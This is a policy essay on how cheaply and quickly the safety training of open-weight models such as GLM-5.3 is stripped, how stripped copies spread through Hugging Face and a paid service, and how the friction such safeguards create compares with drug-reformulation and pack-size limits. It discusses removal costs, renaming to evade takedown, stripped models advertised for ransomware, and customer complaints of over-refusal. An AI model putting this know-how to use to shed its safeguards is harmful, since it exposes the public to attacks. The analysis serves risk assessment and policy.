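Fine-tuning a model with 7 billion parameters for ten thousand steps costs only about $200, according to one rough estimate from 2026. O'Brien and colleagues report that their fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two GPUs, or 34 GPU-hours, so the estimate works out to about $6 per GPU-hour. At the $2 per GPU-hour that Anthropic's figures imply, the same run would cost about $70.

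The filtered models withstood the $200 of fine-tuning, so defeating the filter would cost more than that, perhaps $400 and perhaps $40,000. This does not apply if the person also supplies the missing information, because the defence had already failed in that case. At the same rate of two cents a step, the several hundred steps that defeat other defences would cost less than $20 on a model of this size. Removing GLM-5.3's refusals cost far more because the model is much larger, and its safety training was not necessarily any stronger.

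Suppose that researchers found a safeguard that cost $10,000 to defeat. The research group Epoch AI estimates that hardware delivers about 1.4 times as much computing per dollar each year, and that better training methods cut the computing needed for a given level of performance about threefold. Together these would make costs fall 4.2-fold a year. If costs fall by a factor of *r* each year, the barrier after *t* years is $10,000 divided by *r* to the power *t*:

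| Time | Costs fall 1.4-fold a year | Costs fall 4.2-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Today | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| After one year | $7,100 | $2,400 |
| After two years | $5,100 | $570 |
| After three years | $3,600 | $135 |

For the cost of defeating the safeguard to stay above $10,000 for the full three years, it would have to be about $27,000 today if it falls at the slower rate, or $741,000 if it falls at the faster one. Those figures are about 140 and 3,700 times the $200 minimum.

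After three years, the costs projected by the two rates differ by a factor of 27, entirely because of better training methods. The slower rate seems the better guide to the cost of removal, because the threefold improvement applies to training new models and does not automatically make an existing model cheaper to change. But people can also get better at removing safeguards. Anthropic estimates that experience alone would cut the cost for GLM-5.3 by a factor of 3.7, a larger reduction than three years of hardware progress would bring.

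Better training methods also lower the limit on what any safeguard can achieve. Nobody would pay more to defeat a safeguard than to train a similar model without it, and the cost of training does fall at the faster rate. A model that costs $10 million to train today would cost about $135,000 in three years.

The result also depends on how resistance grows with model size, which nobody appears to have measured for filtering. A simple assumption is that defeating the filter costs $200 × (*N* / 7 billion)^*k*, where *N* is the number of parameters. If *k* is 1, the cost rises in proportion to size and would be $20,000 for a model with 700 billion parameters, less than even the $27,000 needed at the slower rate. Reaching $741,000 would require a *k* of about 1.8.

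A value that high seems unlikely. The compute needed for each training step grows roughly in proportion to model size, so *k* can be well above 1 only if larger models also need many more steps. Larger models tend to learn from fewer examples than small ones, which suggests they don't. Hossain and colleagues also found no extra resistance in preliminary tests of larger models, although those tests concerned refusals.

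These sums apply only to people who strip a model themselves. Vonk reports that modified versions of GLM-5.3 were online within days of its release, so others could use one without paying for the removal.

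## Why one removal can serve every user

Drug users can share methods for defeating a reformulated OxyContin tablet, as they did on the forums, but someone still has to apply them to every tablet. A dealer with 600 customers who each take one pill a day would have to defeat 600 pills a day.

Only one person needs to remove a model's safety training, because anyone can copy the altered file. The share of would-be misusers who can defeat the training therefore depends on whether someone has published an altered copy. Until then, they have to remove the training themselves. Afterward, they only need to find a copy and run it. The share who can do that is probably much larger, since running a model takes less skill than changing one.

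Copying also spreads the cost of removal across users. If 580 people used the copy of GLM-5.3 whose safeguards Anthropic removed for $4,400, the cost would come to less than $8 each. A defence that made removal ten times as expensive would raise that to about $76. By contrast, if a tablet takes ten times as much work to defeat, every person who tampers with one must do all of the extra work.

### An invented example

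Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people want to misuse a new open-weight model. Twenty of them could remove its safeguard themselves, and 600, including those 20, could run a copy from which someone else had removed it. Before anyone uploads such a copy, the safeguard stops 980 people. Afterwards it stops 400. The original model's safety training is unchanged, but the other 580 people can now use the uploaded copy instead.

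The example assumes that everyone who could use a copy goes looking for one, which is too pessimistic. Changing the other assumptions gives these results:

| Change | Stopped before the first upload | Stopped after it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 980 | 400 |
| Only 2 people can strip the model | 998 | 400 |
| 100 people can strip it | 900 | 400 |
| Only 300 people can run a copy | 980 | 700 |
| 900 people can run a copy | 980 | 100 |
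| A quarter of the 580 who need a copy don't trust it | 980 | 545 |

Once someone publishes a copy of the model without its safeguards, others can download it, so it no longer matters how many people can remove the safeguards themselves. A developer who spends money on tamper resistance therefore benefits only if it delays or prevents that first upload.

The upload might never happen if very few people can strip the model. Suppose each person who can do so has a 5% chance of publishing the result, independently of the others. With 20 such people, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. With two people, it is about 10%. So greater tamper resistance could matter a lot, even though the table shows it stopping only 18 more people before the upload.

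Besides would-be misusers, hobbyists, researchers and companies also strip models, and some of them publish the results. If 200 people in all can strip the model, someone is practically certain to upload a stripped copy. A defence that stopped nine-tenths of them would still leave the 64% chance of an upload.

A delay helps for as long as it lasts. If the first upload comes after *d* days, the average number of people stopped on any day of the first year is 400 + 580 × *d* / 365:

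| Delay before the first upload | Average number stopped over the first year |
|---|---|
| 3 days | 405 |
| 14 days | 422 |
| 30 days | 448 |
| 90 days | 543 |
| Half a year | 690 |

These averages assume that people find the copy the moment it appears, so the true figures would be somewhat higher. They may also understate the value of delay for cyberattacks. If defenders use the time to fix flaws in their software, those flaws stay fixed after the copy arrives. Z.ai gave security partners early access to GLM-5.3, which may have helped in this way.

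### How soon a stripped version appeared

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026 and published the weights on August 28, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026). *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (Wright, 2026) reports that on August 31, three days after the weights came out, a startup in Palo Alto, California, launched a version without most of the refusals. The startup did this despite Z.ai's extra work on the safeguards. In the example, a three-day delay stops five more people on average.

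The startup runs its altered model itself and sells access instead of letting customers download the weights, according to famesystems' *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026). But other people's modified versions were also online within days.

Ordinary copies of the model spread just as fast. By September 2, one set of compressed versions, which need less memory than the original, had reached 74,544 downloads, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. Those versions still had their safety training, and one person can download a file many times, but the figure gives an idea of how many users a stripped copy could reach by the same route.

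### What people can find on Hugging Face

*Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with labels such as "uncensored" or "abliterated", another word for stripped.

The labelled models would be about 0.2% of the platform's public models, based on a November scan of all nearly 3.3 million of them described in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026). The count is rough because uploaders choose the labels, and nobody seems to have checked how many of these models comply with harmful requests. Some are probably versions of the same model in different sizes, and others may be too old or too small to be of much use. But the count also misses any stripped model that its uploader didn't label.

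A would-be misuser needs only one good stripped model, so it hardly matters whether there are 6,500 or 650. It matters more whether the most capable open-weight models have been stripped, and by November they had been. Stokel-Walker found modified versions of GLM-5.3, Kimi K3.1 and DeepSeek 4.1, some of them openly advertised for cyberattacks. The creators of one GLM-5.3 version claimed that it had produced working ransomware in their tests.

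Hugging Face does sometimes remove models. Its content policy forbids models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. In early October it took down a stripped version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. In November the same uploader still had another stripped version on the platform, under a more neutral name. Users had to accept conditions before downloading it, and the uploader claimed that it refused just 7.5% of harmful requests.

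Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it removed one such model and left others. Stokel-Walker points out that stripping a model of its safeguards doesn't prove that anyone designed it for attacks, so the policy doesn't clearly cover most of the 6,500. Judging by this one case, the platform acts on how an uploader describes a model rather than on what the model will do, and an uploader can get around that kind of rule by changing the name.

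### Stripped models as a paid service

The Palo Alto startup's customers don't need to download anything. They pay $20 a month (Mills, 2026, *AI Safety Removal Service Sells for $20 a Month*). 220 monthly subscriptions would bring in as much as Anthropic spent on computing to remove the same model's safeguards, although the startup also has to pay to run the model. A business can therefore justify a removal cost that would put off a hobbyist.

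The service is meant for companies that test their own defences, analyse malicious software or check how AI agents behave under attack. Pixel Magazine's *Startup vende modelos de IA “desguardados” como serviço pronto a usar* (2026) accepts that such customers exist, but objects that removing the need for the hardware and the huge download also makes misuse easier. In the example, such a service raises the number of people who can run a copy, perhaps well above 600.

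It also has a weakness for misusers that a downloaded file doesn't, because the company can see what customers ask for and cut them off. The company already sets some limits, and a spokesperson told Wright that its models won't write descriptions of child sexual abuse or self-harm. A government could order the company to check its customers or to close, but that order wouldn't affect people who already have a stripped copy on their own machines.

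### Why some people still couldn't use a copy

The largest models need expensive hardware, but people can rent it by the hour. KIberblick says the smallest version of GLM-5.3 needs at least 217 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary laptop has, and calls the hurdle brutal. Data-centre processors commonly have 80 gigabytes each, so three or four should be enough. At $2 an hour per processor, the rate Anthropic's figures imply, that would cost $6 to $8 an hour. This price would put off people who are merely curious, but not a criminal who expects to make money.

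Smaller models lower the hurdle further. Vonk describes a session in which Anthropic had GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller model from the same family, turn a known flaw in the Chrome browser into a working attack. The model took eight hours and needed 20 minutes of a person's attention. At Z.ai's prices, the run would have cost $20.40. Hardware costs probably limit how many people can run the largest models, but this offers less protection each time a smaller model catches up.

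Stripping the safeguards can damage the model, but the tests by Anthropic and by Hossain and colleagues showed that it doesn't have to. Because users can copy a stripped model, the quality of the best attempt matters more than that of the average one, provided that users can tell which attempt is best.

The Palo Alto startup offers weaker evidence on this point. Pixel Magazine reports that in the startup's own tests, its version of GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding software flaws, and solved 105 tasks in two hours on ExploitGym, a test of exploiting them. Z.ai published the same scores for the original model. Repeated runs of such tests rarely give identical results, so the startup may have reused Z.ai's numbers.

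Users also have reason to distrust files from strangers. The November scan that Faisal describes found five models that carried malicious code. Two were advertised as "uncensored" and contained a program that gives an outsider control of the user's computer. People had downloaded the five a total of 2,428 times. The risk of malware might scare off some would-be misusers, but five bad files among 3.3 million are a weak deterrent, and people can stick to uploaders with a good reputation. Such a scan also can't show whether a stripped model gives reliable answers.

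Finally, platforms can remove copies, sometimes quickly. When the security firm JFrog found a group of 13 malicious uploads on November 24, Hugging Face disabled them the same day, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). The uploads contained code that steals passwords, which a platform can ban without much argument. One of them had not triggered an automatic warning.

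Removing a file from one platform doesn't remove it from other platforms or from the computers of people who have already downloaded it. After Hugging Face disabled the five models from the November scan, a copy of one was still available elsewhere. The original OxyContin gradually ran out after Purdue stopped shipping it because people used up the tablets, but a model file can be used any number of times. Takedowns can still make a copy harder to find, which helps against people who would give up after a short search.

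### Whether platforms should host stripped models

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that freely available stripped models are "a natural magnet for the bad guys". Woodward accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but he sees a difference between that and offering the result to everyone. In the invented example, offering it to everyone extends access to the 580 people who can run a copy but can't make one.

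Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks that the benefits of stripped models don't outweigh the risks and that nobody can control a model after its release. Her view appears in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese account of the Transformer investigation. George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, called stripped models "certainly problematic", although his company sells protection against hackers and so has a commercial reason to stress the threat.

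The developer of one tool for removing safety training says that most of the demand comes from legitimate research. The developer has an interest in saying so, and nobody seems to have measured what share of the demand that is. But legitimate demand does exist. Woodward agrees that security professionals can use unrestricted models to investigate flaws. Wright reports that when Anthropic released its closed model Fable 5 in June, many customers complained that it refused harmless questions about cybersecurity and biology.

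Defenders of open models often cite the break-in at Hugging Face, because commercial models refused to help with the investigation. The case is a better argument for open weights than for models with their safeguards removed. *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach* (Udinmwen, 2026) identifies the model that helped as Z.ai's GLM-5.2, apparently in its ordinary version.

Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, argued in an open letter in July that open weights allow a broad community of researchers to improve a model's safeguards, as Wright reports in *AI's 'Abliteration' Problem Is Bigger Than China* (2026). Huang's opinion matters more here because of Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face. But researchers can look for flaws in the original file, so his argument also doesn't require anyone to host copies with the safeguards removed.

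Some safety research needs models with their safeguards removed. Anthropic and Thinking Machines could make their own, but a university group with little money might depend on a public platform. A ready-made copy would save that group the computing cost and weeks of learning how to remove the safeguards.

Andrew Arditi, a researcher whose 2024 work helped lay the scientific basis for removing refusals, told Stokel-Walker, "I honestly feel a bit torn". According to 何, Arditi wants researchers to look for a middle course that lets people adapt a model to their needs without removing nearly all of its restrictions. That would suit the security analyst who only needs a model to stop refusing to read malicious code, but it wouldn't stop anyone from removing more restrictions from the same weights.

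Platforms could also keep stripped versions of the most capable models behind an identity check, which professional defenders and university researchers could pass easily. Users of the remaining GLM-5.3 copy had to click to accept conditions, which keeps nobody out. The case for a check is much weaker for small, old models, which add little to what anyone can already do. The benefit of a check depends on how many people would look elsewhere. If half of the 580 people in the example gave up, the safeguard would stop 690 people instead of 400, but if all of them found the same file on another site, it would still stop only 400.

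## Whom friction stops

How many people give up on finding a stripped model depends on what they want it for and how badly they want it.

### Friction, deterrence and prevention

Friction discourages people by making an act take more effort, and deterrence does so by attaching consequences to it. People can still go ahead in either case, whereas prevention makes the act impossible for them, however much they want to do it.

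A pill that is tedious to crush creates only friction, whereas a pill containing an antagonist that causes withdrawal when injected works mostly by deterrence. The antagonist doesn't make the pill harder to inject, but people who depend on opioids have good reason to fear withdrawal. The antagonist deters only people who know about it in advance, and it works less well on people who aren't dependent, because for them it only spoils the high.

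A download page where users must accept conditions, like the one for the stripped copy of GLM-5.3, prevents nothing and adds almost no friction. It could deter people if they expected somebody to enforce the conditions, for instance by checking users' identities and taking violators to court. Otherwise it only creates a record that the user agreed to the conditions.

A removable refusal only slows people who can strip it from the model or find a stripped copy, but it effectively stops everyone else, at least until a copy they can use becomes available.

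The political scientist Margaret Roberts found that friction works well in Chinese internet censorship. People in China can get past the national firewall with a virtual private network, but few do. According to Stanford's *China’s Great Firewall Is Built on Friction-based Censorship, Says Margaret Roberts*, most find it not worth the bother, and fear of punishment is not necessarily the reason.

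Roberts told Farrell in *China is weaponizing online distraction* that this kind of censorship steers people elsewhere without making it obvious. A model's refusal is much easier to notice, which may prompt some people to look for a way around it. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that when a chatbot repeats a refusal word for word, users either escalate or stop. Their choice presumably depends on how much they care about the answer.

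### Six kinds of user

| User | What a removable refusal changes |
|---|---|
| Never seeks harm | Nothing, apart from some unwanted refusals of harmless requests |
| Meets harm by accident | The model declines to give a harmful answer that the person never wanted |
| Acts on impulse | The urge has time to pass |
| Is curious | Most attempts end, because the answer wasn't worth much effort |
| Is opportunistic, and would do harm if it were cheap and easy | Harm costs more, until someone offers a ready-made copy |
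| Is determined | The person loses some time or money |

The same person can belong in different rows on different days. Someone who is furious one night may have calmed down or started to plan by morning.

Nobody has measured how users of open-weight models divide among these groups. *State of AI* (2026), the largest study of what people do with AI models, analysed more than 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter. It found heavy use of open-weight models and a surprisingly large amount of creative roleplay, alongside coding. But classifying a task as roleplay doesn't show whether the user meant harm. The data also leave out people who run models on their own machines, where nobody else can enforce a refusal.

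Counts of stripped models don't help much either, because they don't show how many people use each file. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) collected 17,104 models from Hugging Face using search terms such as "uncensored" and the names of popular models. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the security company 10a Labs, identified 3,471 original stripped models published there between January 2024 and March 2026, plus 8,164 compressed copies.

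### People who leave the safeguard in place

A safeguard that anyone can remove still works on people who never try to remove it. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) tested modified and unmodified models on requests for things like election disinformation and help with crimes. The unmodified models complied with 19.2% of the requests on average, and the modified ones with far more. An unmodified model will therefore usually refuse someone who makes a dangerous request without having set out to.

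That protection matters most where nobody has added another safeguard. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with the company Censys, found 175,000 publicly reachable computers running open models without the screening and monitoring that commercial services provide. Nearly half were set up so that the model could run code or operate other software. On many of these machines, the refusals trained into the model may be the only safeguard.

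According to TechInformed, the researchers also found at least 201 machines, about 0.1% of the total, using standard instructions that tell a model to drop its safety rules. The true share must be higher, because the researchers could read the instructions on only some machines, and the count leaves out any that ran stripped weights. The figure is consistent with most operators leaving the defaults alone, but it can't establish that they do.

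In a hosted product, the company that runs the model decides for all its customers whether to keep the safety training. A child using a homework app built on an open-weight model can't remove that training, but depends on the app's maker not to weaken it. Nobody seems to have measured how much safety training in open-weight models protects children, separately from the age checks and filters a host may add.

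Some evidence about people in crisis comes from *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026), which tested 17 chatbots in 2,550 simulated conversations. In each, a user spoke of suicidal thoughts and then kept turning down suggestions to seek outside help. The researchers counted how many times the user could decline, up to ten, before the chatbot stopped suggesting it. The averages ranged from 0.01 for Claude Opus 5.5 to 9.94 for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

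The typical open-weight model stopped suggesting helplines after 0.47 refusals, compared with 2.61 for the developers' flagship models. The difference was not statistically significant, which is unsurprising with so few chatbots. Persistence also doesn't guarantee good care. One model that stopped mentioning helplines kept asking whether the user was safe, and repeating the same suggestion ten times could drive someone away. Still, the spread shows how much the developer's choice of default matters to someone in no state to compare models.

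### Britain's limits on packs of paracetamol

The best-measured case of small friction in medicines is a UK rule that, from September 1998, limited packs of paracetamol (acetaminophen) to 32 tablets in pharmacies and 16 in other shops. Morgan, Griffiths and Majeed (2007), in *Interrupted Time-Series Analysis of Regulations to Reduce Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Poisoning*, explain that the law allowed up to 100 tablets in a single purchase, but retailers voluntarily agreed to sell no more than 32. Interviews had shown that many people who took overdoses acted on impulse and used what they had at home, so smaller packs would leave them with fewer tablets to take.

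The rule is easy to get around. Keele University's *Shops selling too much paracetamol, survey reveals* describes a survey in which some shops sold test shoppers more than the law allows. The limit of 32 per purchase is even weaker because it is still voluntary. In May 2026 the government said the medicines regulator was exploring legislation against excessive sales, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *MHRA is ‘exploring legislative actions’ to restrict paracetamol sales, says health minister* (2026).

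Even so, Gunnell, Hawton and Bennewith (2013), in *A multicentre programme of clinical and public health research*, found that after the law, suicides and possible suicides involving paracetamol in England and Wales were about 17 a quarter, or 43%, below the number expected from the earlier trend. Over eleven and a quarter years, that comes to 765 fewer deaths, or 990 if accidents are included. The margin of error was wide, at 9 to 25 deaths a quarter, or 405 to 1,125 over the whole period. A more cautious method, which assumed that deaths would not have risen without the law, put the fall at 36%.

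The number of people who came to hospital in Oxford after non-fatal paracetamol overdoses did not fall, averaging 567 a year before the law and 602 afterwards. Earlier work by the same group had found that people took fewer tablets, so the law seems to have made overdoses smaller but not less frequent. By contrast, *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction* (Steeg, Ledden and colleagues, 2025), an overview of 20 reviews, concludes that pack limits reduced hospital admissions but had mixed effects on deaths.

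### Whether the pack limit caused the fall

Morgan and colleagues also found that paracetamol deaths dropped suddenly after the law, by 2.69 per million people. But deaths involving aspirin and antidepressants fell similarly, and the law is very unlikely to have made antidepressants safer. They concluded that the drop might be part of a wider decline in fatal drug poisoning.

Buckley and Gunnell (2007), in *Does Restricting Pack Size of Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Reduce Suicides?*, replied that each comparison had another explanation. The law also limited packs of aspirin, so a fall in aspirin deaths is evidence that the law worked. Doctors were moving patients to antidepressants that are less dangerous in overdose. They added that failing to rule out coincidence does not prove that the law had no effect. But they accepted that its effect was "far more modest than hoped", and partly blamed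 poor enforcement. They also accepted that two Scottish studies had found no change.

The 2013 study, which Gunnell also co-wrote, answers part of the objection. Deaths from other drugs fell by 25% over the same years, but they fell gradually, while paracetamol deaths dropped suddenly when the law took effect. Adjusting for the other drugs barely changed the estimate. But manufacturers had started changing their packs nine months before the law took effect, and when the researchers moved the starting point back to that date, the sudden drop disappeared and only a downward trend remained.

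If paracetamol deaths would have fallen by 25% anyway, as deaths from other drugs did, then by a crude calculation the law accounts for about 320 of the 765. The law probably saved lives, perhaps several hundred, but this evidence can't support a figure as exact as 765.

### Impulse and planning

Gunnell and colleagues also interviewed 60 patients in Oxford who had taken larger overdoses. Half had acted within an hour of first thinking about it, and a quarter within 15 minutes. Yet 52 of the 58 who answered the question said they would have taken an overdose even if the packs had been smaller.

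That answer doesn't contradict the fall in deaths. More than half of the patients had taken all the tablets they had, so many would have taken fewer if there had been fewer in the house. The interviewers also met only people whom the limit had failed to stop, because anyone who gave up for lack of tablets didn't end up in the hospital.

The limit had less effect on people who planned their overdoses. Nine of the patients knew about it and got around it. Ireland introduced even smaller packs in 2001, but overdoses there were about as large as in England, and people used more packs. An Australian study, *A comprehensive overview of paracetamol poisoning admissions and long-term outcomes*, supports smaller packs as a way to limit impulsive overdoses but predicts little effect on whether people overdose again.

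Measures that come closer to preventing an act have a much larger effect. In the most rigorous review that Steeg and colleagues included, suicides at bridges and similar sites fell by 91% after authorities installed barriers. That figure counts only deaths at the protected sites, whereas the paracetamol estimates cover two whole countries, so the two aren't strictly comparable. The gap is still large enough to suggest that a barrier people can't get past works differently from one that slows them down.

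The closest parallels in AI are harms that people commit on impulse, such as making a fake nude picture of a classmate after a quarrel. A refusal may delay someone until the anger fades. It can't delay someone who already has a model without safeguards on their computer, just as the pack limit did little for a household that had stocked up. Nobody has tested whether people acting on impulse give up when a model refuses.

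Developing a biological weapon or a serious cyberattack takes weeks or longer, and the people involved expect obstacles. The paracetamol evidence gives no reason to think that a model's refusal would stop them if they could remove it.

### The curious and the opportunistic

In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) studied public cybercrime forums to see what members do with AI. Their main sample contained 97,895 discussions started between November 2022 and December 2025, and they later extended it to July 2026. They read several thousand of the discussions closely.

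People on the forums were very interested in "Dark AI", meaning models sold or shared without safeguards. They mostly asked for free access, speculated about the future and posted excitedly about getting a model to talk about crime in very general terms. Hughes and colleagues compare this to other ways newcomers play at being hackers. Refusals make the models less fun for these curious users, and removing the refusals seems to add little danger.

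Opportunistic users respond strongly to convenience. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used stripped models. One family of models powered 30% of them, mainly because developers could install it with one command. New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The growth began when stripped models became easier to install, several months before the number of stripped models rose sharply. If even programmers who want a stripped model choose the one that is least trouble, people with less skill probably do too.

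10a Labs classed 25% of the applications as explicitly malicious and 75% as ambiguous. General chatbots were the largest category, at 37%. Each application counts equally, however many people use it, so the figures don't show what share of users mean harm.

Friction also appears to limit who makes sexual images of real people without their consent. In 2023 one forum member was selling such images for $1 each, and Hughes and colleagues argue that this market exists partly because safeguards stop most people from making the images themselves. In early 2026 the image generator of Grok, xAI's chatbot, was available on the social network X with very few restrictions, and users made so many of these images that there were calls to ban the platform. Grok is a hosted product, so nobody had to remove any safeguards. The episode suggests that many people will make such images only if it takes no effort.

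Hughes and colleagues propose measuring how well safeguards work by tracking the prices of services that get around them, much as researchers tracked the street price of reformulated pills. A stronger safeguard should raise these prices because it makes the seller's work harder. Nobody appears to have tracked them yet.

### What determined criminals gain

Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that models stripped of their safeguards had helped beginners learn hacking or build working tools. Beginners mostly relied on scripts other people had written. Experienced members used mainstream AI products for ordinary programming, which rarely triggers a refusal.

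Hughes and colleagues also conclude that safeguards work better than critics assume. From late 2024, forum members complained that ways of bypassing mainstream chatbots' safeguards were hard to find and often stopped working within days. The extra effort was enough to hold back crime on a large scale, although the researchers accept that it cannot stop motivated attackers.

But that success was limited to hosted models. Forum members turned to open models because a bypass that works on a downloaded model keeps working permanently. They were put off because the open models were slower, needed expensive hardware and gave worse answers, and safety training did little to deter them.

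That obstacle is shrinking as open-weight models catch up, and the study's data end before the release of GLM-5.3. Beginners gained little from models with their safeguards removed, partly because they couldn't judge or repair the code they got. Being able to judge and repair code matters less when a model does the whole job itself, as GLM-5.3-Flash did with the Chrome flaw.

The forums are also open to anyone, so Hughes and colleagues could not observe private groups or government hackers, who have the most skill and the least reason to discuss their methods in public. They argue that a real breakthrough would have led people to trade new tools on the forums, which is plausible for ordinary crime but less so for espionage. There is therefore no measurement of how much stripped models help the most determined users.

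### Removal as evidence of intent

A safeguard might help to prove a crime it failed to stop, because someone who removed a model's refusals is harder to believe if they then claim to have received dangerous instructions by accident. 10a Labs calls the lack of safeguards in the applications it studied "a deliberate design choice". No court seems to have ruled on what such a choice proves.

Removing a model's safeguards is stronger evidence that someone wanted an unrestricted model than that they intended harm. Security analysts and novelists may want one too, and some people weaken a model's refusals without meaning to. People who download a copy that someone else has modified haven't removed anything, though choosing a file labelled "uncensored" suggests they knew what they were getting.

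Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of people who plan a crime with AI use a stripped model, compared with 2% of everyone else. Learning that someone uses a stripped model then multiplies the odds that they are planning a crime by 20. If only one user in 10,000 is planning one, the probability for someone with a stripped model is still about 1 in 500. But if other evidence already puts the probability of guilt at 50%, the stripped model raises it to about 95%. So the police would have little reason to investigate everyone who downloads a stripped model, but a prosecutor who already has a suspect and a victim could make good use of evidence that the suspect used one.

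How a person came to seek a model stripped of its safeguards could matter more than having the file. Someone who asks an ordinary model for help with an attack, is refused, and then looks for a stripped copy has persisted after a warning. But many refusals are mistaken, so a court would need to know what the person asked. If all of this happened on the person's own computer, investigators would have to seize the computer to find out.

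This kind of evidence would deter people only if they expected investigators to look for it. It might deter a company with a reputation to protect, but probably not someone acting on impulse or a hacker working for a foreign government.

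## Where blocked opioid users went

A tablet that is hard to crush can stop people from snorting OxyContin without stopping them from taking opioids. Some switch to another drug, find another seller, or take the same drug in a different way, all of which are forms of displacement. Whether a safeguard saves lives depends on how many people make such a change and how dangerous their new choice is.

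Cicero and Ellis heard from people in treatment who had switched to heroin, but a few dozen interviews can't show whether the new OxyContin tablet prevented more deaths than it caused. Economists who compared death rates between states found that until about 2013, extra heroin deaths roughly equalled the deaths the tablet prevented. A later study concluded that the tablet eventually increased total deaths substantially.

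### How much displacement cancels the benefit

Suppose a safeguard blocks users who would each have suffered one unit of harm. If a share *s* of them switch to something *h* times as harmful and the rest stop, the average harm per blocked user becomes *s* × *h*. The safeguard therefore reduces total harm only when *s* × *h* is below 1.

*How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* (Evans, Lieber and Power, 2018) estimates that 0.15% of people who use painkillers recreationally die of an opioid overdose each year, compared with 0.5% of people who use heroin. By this rough estimate of *h*, heroin is about 3.3 times as deadly as recreational painkiller use, so the new tablet would save lives only if fewer than 30% of the people it blocked switched to heroin.

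In an illustrative group of 1,000 blocked users, 1.5 a year would have died if they had stayed on painkillers. If 20% switch to heroin, one of those 200 dies each year, so *s* × *h* is 0.67 and the safeguard prevents one death every two years. If 40% switch, two die each year, so *s* × *h* is 1.33 and the safeguard causes one extra death every two years, even though the other 600 people have given up opioids.

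In Cicero and Ellis's interviews, 51 people had replaced OxyContin with other drugs and five had quit. Among those who switched drugs and whose answers the researchers could classify, 70% had moved to heroin. If the same share applies to all 51, about 36 of the 56 people moved to heroin, or 64%, which is more than twice the limit. But people who switch to heroin are more likely to end up in treatment, so the share among all blocked users was probably lower. People dependent enough to need treatment had probably also faced a higher-than-average risk on OxyContin, which would make *h* smaller for them.

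The rule is only a first approximation. It leaves out harm to anyone other than the blocked users, as well as people who never start on a drug because of the safeguard. It also treats *h* as fixed, although an illegal drug can become more dangerous after people switch to it. If heroin became six times as deadly as painkillers, the safeguard would do more harm than good even if only 20% of blocked users switched.

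### Heroin deaths where OxyContin misuse had been common

Purdue replaced the tablet nationwide at once, so researchers had no unaffected state for comparison. Alpert and colleagues instead compared states with different rates of OxyContin misuse before the change. In household surveys from 2004 to 2009, the share of people who had misused OxyContin in the past year ranged from 0.26% in Illinois to 1.15% in Rhode Island. If the new tablet led people to switch to heroin, heroin deaths should have risen more in high-misuse states like Rhode Island, and only after 2010.

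They first checked that the new tablet had a bigger effect in states where misuse had been more common. Misuse fell by nearly half in the quarter of states where it had been most common and rose slightly in the quarter where it had been least common. For each extra percentage point of earlier misuse, the fall was 0.8 percentage points larger.

They then fitted this equation to heroin deaths per 100,000 people in each state *i* and year *t*:

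deaths(*i*, *t*) = *a*(*i*) + *b*(*t*) + *d*(*t*) × earlier misuse(*i*) + error

The term *a* captures lasting differences between states, and *b* captures anything that affected the whole country in a given year, such as a fall in the price of heroin. The term of interest, *d*, measures how many more heroin deaths a state had in that year, relative to 2009, for each extra point of earlier OxyContin misuse.

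Until 2010, *d* was close to zero. States with a lot of OxyContin misuse and states with little had almost the same heroin death rates, and those rates were moving in the same way. The rates began to diverge in 2011, and the gap was wider in 2012 and 2013.

By 2013, each extra percentage point of earlier OxyContin misuse meant about 2.5 more heroin deaths per 100,000. Each point also meant a 0.8-point larger fall in misuse. Alpert and colleagues divided the first number by the second and got 3.1 more heroin deaths per 100,000 for every percentage point by which the new tablet reduced OxyContin misuse.

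A full point is more than the gap between Illinois and Rhode Island. For a more typical difference between states, the estimate is 0.57 extra deaths per 100,000, which is still large compared with the average of 1.06 before the change.

The researchers estimated the national effect by calculating how much heroin deaths would have risen in a hypothetical state with no earlier OxyContin misuse. The national heroin death rate rose by 101% between 2010 and 2013, compared with an estimated 21% in the hypothetical state. They therefore attribute as much as 80% of the rise to the new tablet. No real state had zero misuse, so this figure extrapolates beyond the data and is better read as an upper estimate.

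Alpert and colleagues repeated the calculation in many ways, including these:

| Calculation | Extra heroin deaths per 100,000 in 2013, per point of earlier misuse |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.5 |
| Without Florida | 2.7 |
| Without Florida, Kentucky and West Virginia | 2.2 |
| Western states only | 2.7, with a much wider margin of error |
| Allowing for misuse of painkillers in general | 3.6 |
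| Misuse measured in 2004–05 only | 2.7 |
| Misuse measured in 2008–09 only | 1.3 |

Unusually high survey readings tend to fall back later. This affects the 2004–05 figure less, because that figure uses readings taken years before the change. The much lower 2008–09 figure partly reflects noise in a single survey round, but it is another reason not to rely on the 80%.

Other opioid policies are unlikely to explain the rise in heroin deaths, because they should have had the largest effect where people misused painkillers of all kinds. Alpert and colleagues found that only OxyContin misuse predicted the rise. Heroin prices didn't fall faster in states with more OxyContin misuse, and cocaine deaths didn't follow a similar pattern in those years.

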